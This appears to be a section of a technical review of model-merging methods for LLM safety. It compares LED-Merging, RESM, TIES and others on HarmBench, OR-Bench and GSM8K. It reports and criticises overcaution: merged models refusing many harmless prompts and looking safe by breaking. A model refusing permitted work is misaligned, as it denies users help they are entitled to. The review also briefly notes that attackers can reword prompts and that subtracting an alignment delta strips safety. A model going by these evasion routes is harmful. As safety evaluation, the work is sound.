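| TIES | 45.00; 41.6 | 35.75; 55.37 | 41.25; 53.01, 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 17.25; 47.0 | 36.00; 59.67 | 23.25; 52.92, 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 14.75; 47.2 | 21.00; 49.89 | 20.75; 52.39, 44.6 |

Merging two models with task arithmetic or TIES can make the result less safe than the safer source. Apart from the Mistral merges, the merged models' attack success rates are within about five points of the midpoint between their two sources. The TIES merge of Mistral models was less safe than either source. It complied with 62.00% of the requests, compared with 54.75% for the chat model and 46.00% for the mathematics model.

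LED-Merging's best result is with the code model, where its attack success rate of 14.75% is lower than even the chat model's and its coding score is well above the code model's 33.6. Model Stock did nearly as well on both. The HarmBench scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 prompts, so LED-Merging's lead over Model Stock would be ten answers.

The mathematics merges are failures with every method. Llama-3-8B-Instruct by itself solves 81.05% of GSM8K, slightly more than the mathematics model's 79.00%, yet the LED merge of the two solves only 49.89%. On the harder MATH benchmark it scores 16.12%, below the chat model's 24.56% and the mathematics model's 36.72%. A user who wanted mathematics and safety would do better to keep the chat model unmerged. (Ma and colleagues' text presents 52.39% as the GSM8K result for the two-model merge, but their results table assigns it to the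 merge of all three.)

With Mistral, LED-Merging's attack success rate was 16.00%, far below those of both source models. Preserving the chat model's refusals can't fully explain this, because the chat model complied with more than half of the requests. Two other results suggest that the low rate comes partly from weakening the model. Without the disjoint step, the merged model solved 72.93% of GSM8K and had an attack success rate of 63.00%. With the step, it solved only 50.34% of GSM8K, about the same as the chat model. The attack success rate was lowest, at 7.75%, when the method elected at most 10% of the chat model's weights.

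Ma and colleagues withheld the safety scores of several merges made with other methods because a broken model can look safe. One of these merges repeated a prompt template and gave confused replies. The team didn't test whether its own merges still answer harmless requests, so those merges' low rates of harmful replies could also reflect excessive refusal.

LED-Merging had more settings to tune than task arithmetic, with a share r for each model as well as a coefficient. The paper describes a grid search for the best settings but doesn't mention separate validation prompts. If the search used the test prompts, some of LED-Merging's advantage would come from choosing the settings that scored best on those prompts.

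### Mixing data or merging models

A developer with preference data for several goals can train one model on all of it, or train a model for each goal and merge them. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with DPO on ten preference datasets.

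The data-mixing methods set the proportions by rules of thumb, selected examples with a reward model, or used Hummer, which measures how much the datasets conflict. The merging experiments used five models, three trained on data about a single goal and two on data that combined helpfulness with honesty or with harmlessness. The five were then merged using each of 12 existing methods and a new one, RESM.

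Helpfulness is the average score on eight tests, mostly of mathematics, knowledge and code. Honesty is the share of 500 answers that contain no invented content. Harmlessness is the average of Salad-Bench, which measures how often a model responds safely to harmful prompts, and OR-Bench, which measures how often it answers harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The overall gain is the average relative improvement on these three goals.

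| Llama-3-8B-Instruct version | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best data mixing (Hummer) | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| DELLA with sign election | 58.0 | 54.0 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 11.1% |
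| TSV-Merge | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging balances the three goals better than data mixing does. However, only three of the 12 existing merging methods beat the best data mixture on Llama 3, and only three beat it on Mistral. Plain task arithmetic and TIES did worse than the best mixture on both models. Data mixing also produced the most helpful model on Llama 3, although several merged models were more honest.

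RESM's harmlessness score rose by 35%, but all of this came from OR-Bench. It answered about 560 more of that test's 1,319 harmless prompts than the starting model did, and gave about 23 more unsafe responses to Salad-Bench's 1,817 harmful ones. The gain in harmlessness therefore doesn't mean that the merged models became safer in the usual sense. Many users would welcome this trade, since the starting model refused nearly three quarters of the harmless prompts. But the 35% figure doesn't show the trade, and OR-Bench dominates the overall gain because the starting model scored so low on it.

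Mistral started with a different problem. It answered 74.7% of the harmless prompts but responded safely to only 78.1% of the harmful ones. RESM raised these rates to 80.3% and 84.3%, and its overall gain was 3.4%, compared with 1.5% for Hummer. Every merging method slightly reduced honesty, and data mixing preserved it a little better.

RESM builds on TSV-Merge and its splitting of deltas into components. It gives each model a weight in every layer according to the total size of its unusually large entries. It is also supposed to keep more components in layers where training changed few weights, using the formula

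k = d·(0.2 + 0.6·Ω)

where d is the layer's width and Ω is the share of entries smaller than 0.1. Fine-tuning rarely changes a weight by anything like 0.1, so Ω should be close to 1 in every layer and RESM should keep about 80% of the components everywhere. The adaptive part of the method therefore probably adapts very little at the published setting, and its benefit may come from keeping a different fixed share.

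In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues trained each model on three preference datasets in turn and merged the versions saved along the way. On Llama 3, the last trained version gained 12.2% overall without merging, and RESM raised this to 14.6%. Task arithmetic gained 12.5%, but its Salad-Bench score dropped from 91.2 to 86.1.

All of these deltas start from a chat model and come from similar DPO training, so the comparison is weak evidence about adding a chat vector to a large language delta. It is more useful for deciding what to do after that merge. A developer with preference data for several goals can train one model on a carefully chosen mixture, which is competitive with most merges and avoids training five models.

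### What the safety scores leave out

Most of these tests use a fixed list of harmful prompts, but a real attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. A method that only restores refusals to familiar wording could do well on HarmBench and poorly against such an attacker. *When Skills Meet Safety* addresses this by testing merged models with attacks that adapt to them. Ma and colleagues warn of attacks aimed at the regions their method separates.

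Excessive refusal is the opposite error to harmful compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures both errors and links excessive refusal to stronger safety training. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) found that standard merging methods don't resolve the conflict between the two.

This matters for MergeAlign because its chat vector comes from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answered only 27% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The medical merge may well have inherited that tendency to refuse along with the near-perfect safety score. A medical model that won't discuss overdoses or poisons is of limited use, and the experiment's safety tests and medical benchmarks wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem.

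Thakkar and colleagues acknowledge that MergeAlign also depends on a trustworthy chat model. They tested only one chat model on medicine and finance, and it was already almost perfectly safe by their measures. A community chat model with unknown training would be a riskier source. None of these methods can stop someone who wants an unsafe model, because subtracting an alignment delta can remove the behaviour that adding it supplies, as Song and Zheng point out.

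MergeAlign, LED-Merging and RESM were all developed on Llama, Mistral or Qwen models from 2023 and 2024, which are old by now. In newer work, Choudhary and colleagues used a Gemma 3 model but tested only standard merging methods. They suggest trying LED-Merging on their refusal and grading models, and rescaling the two deltas to equal length before merging.

For chat vectors, the biggest gap is the limited safety testing in languages other than English. The main safety tests of MergeAlign and LED-Merging are in English, and Ma and colleagues leave multilingual merges to future work. Huang and colleagues' Chinese model was safest when it answered mostly in English, so an English test could miss the prompts on which a language merge is weakest. A developer would need to test harmful and harmless prompts in the new language and check which language the refusals are in.
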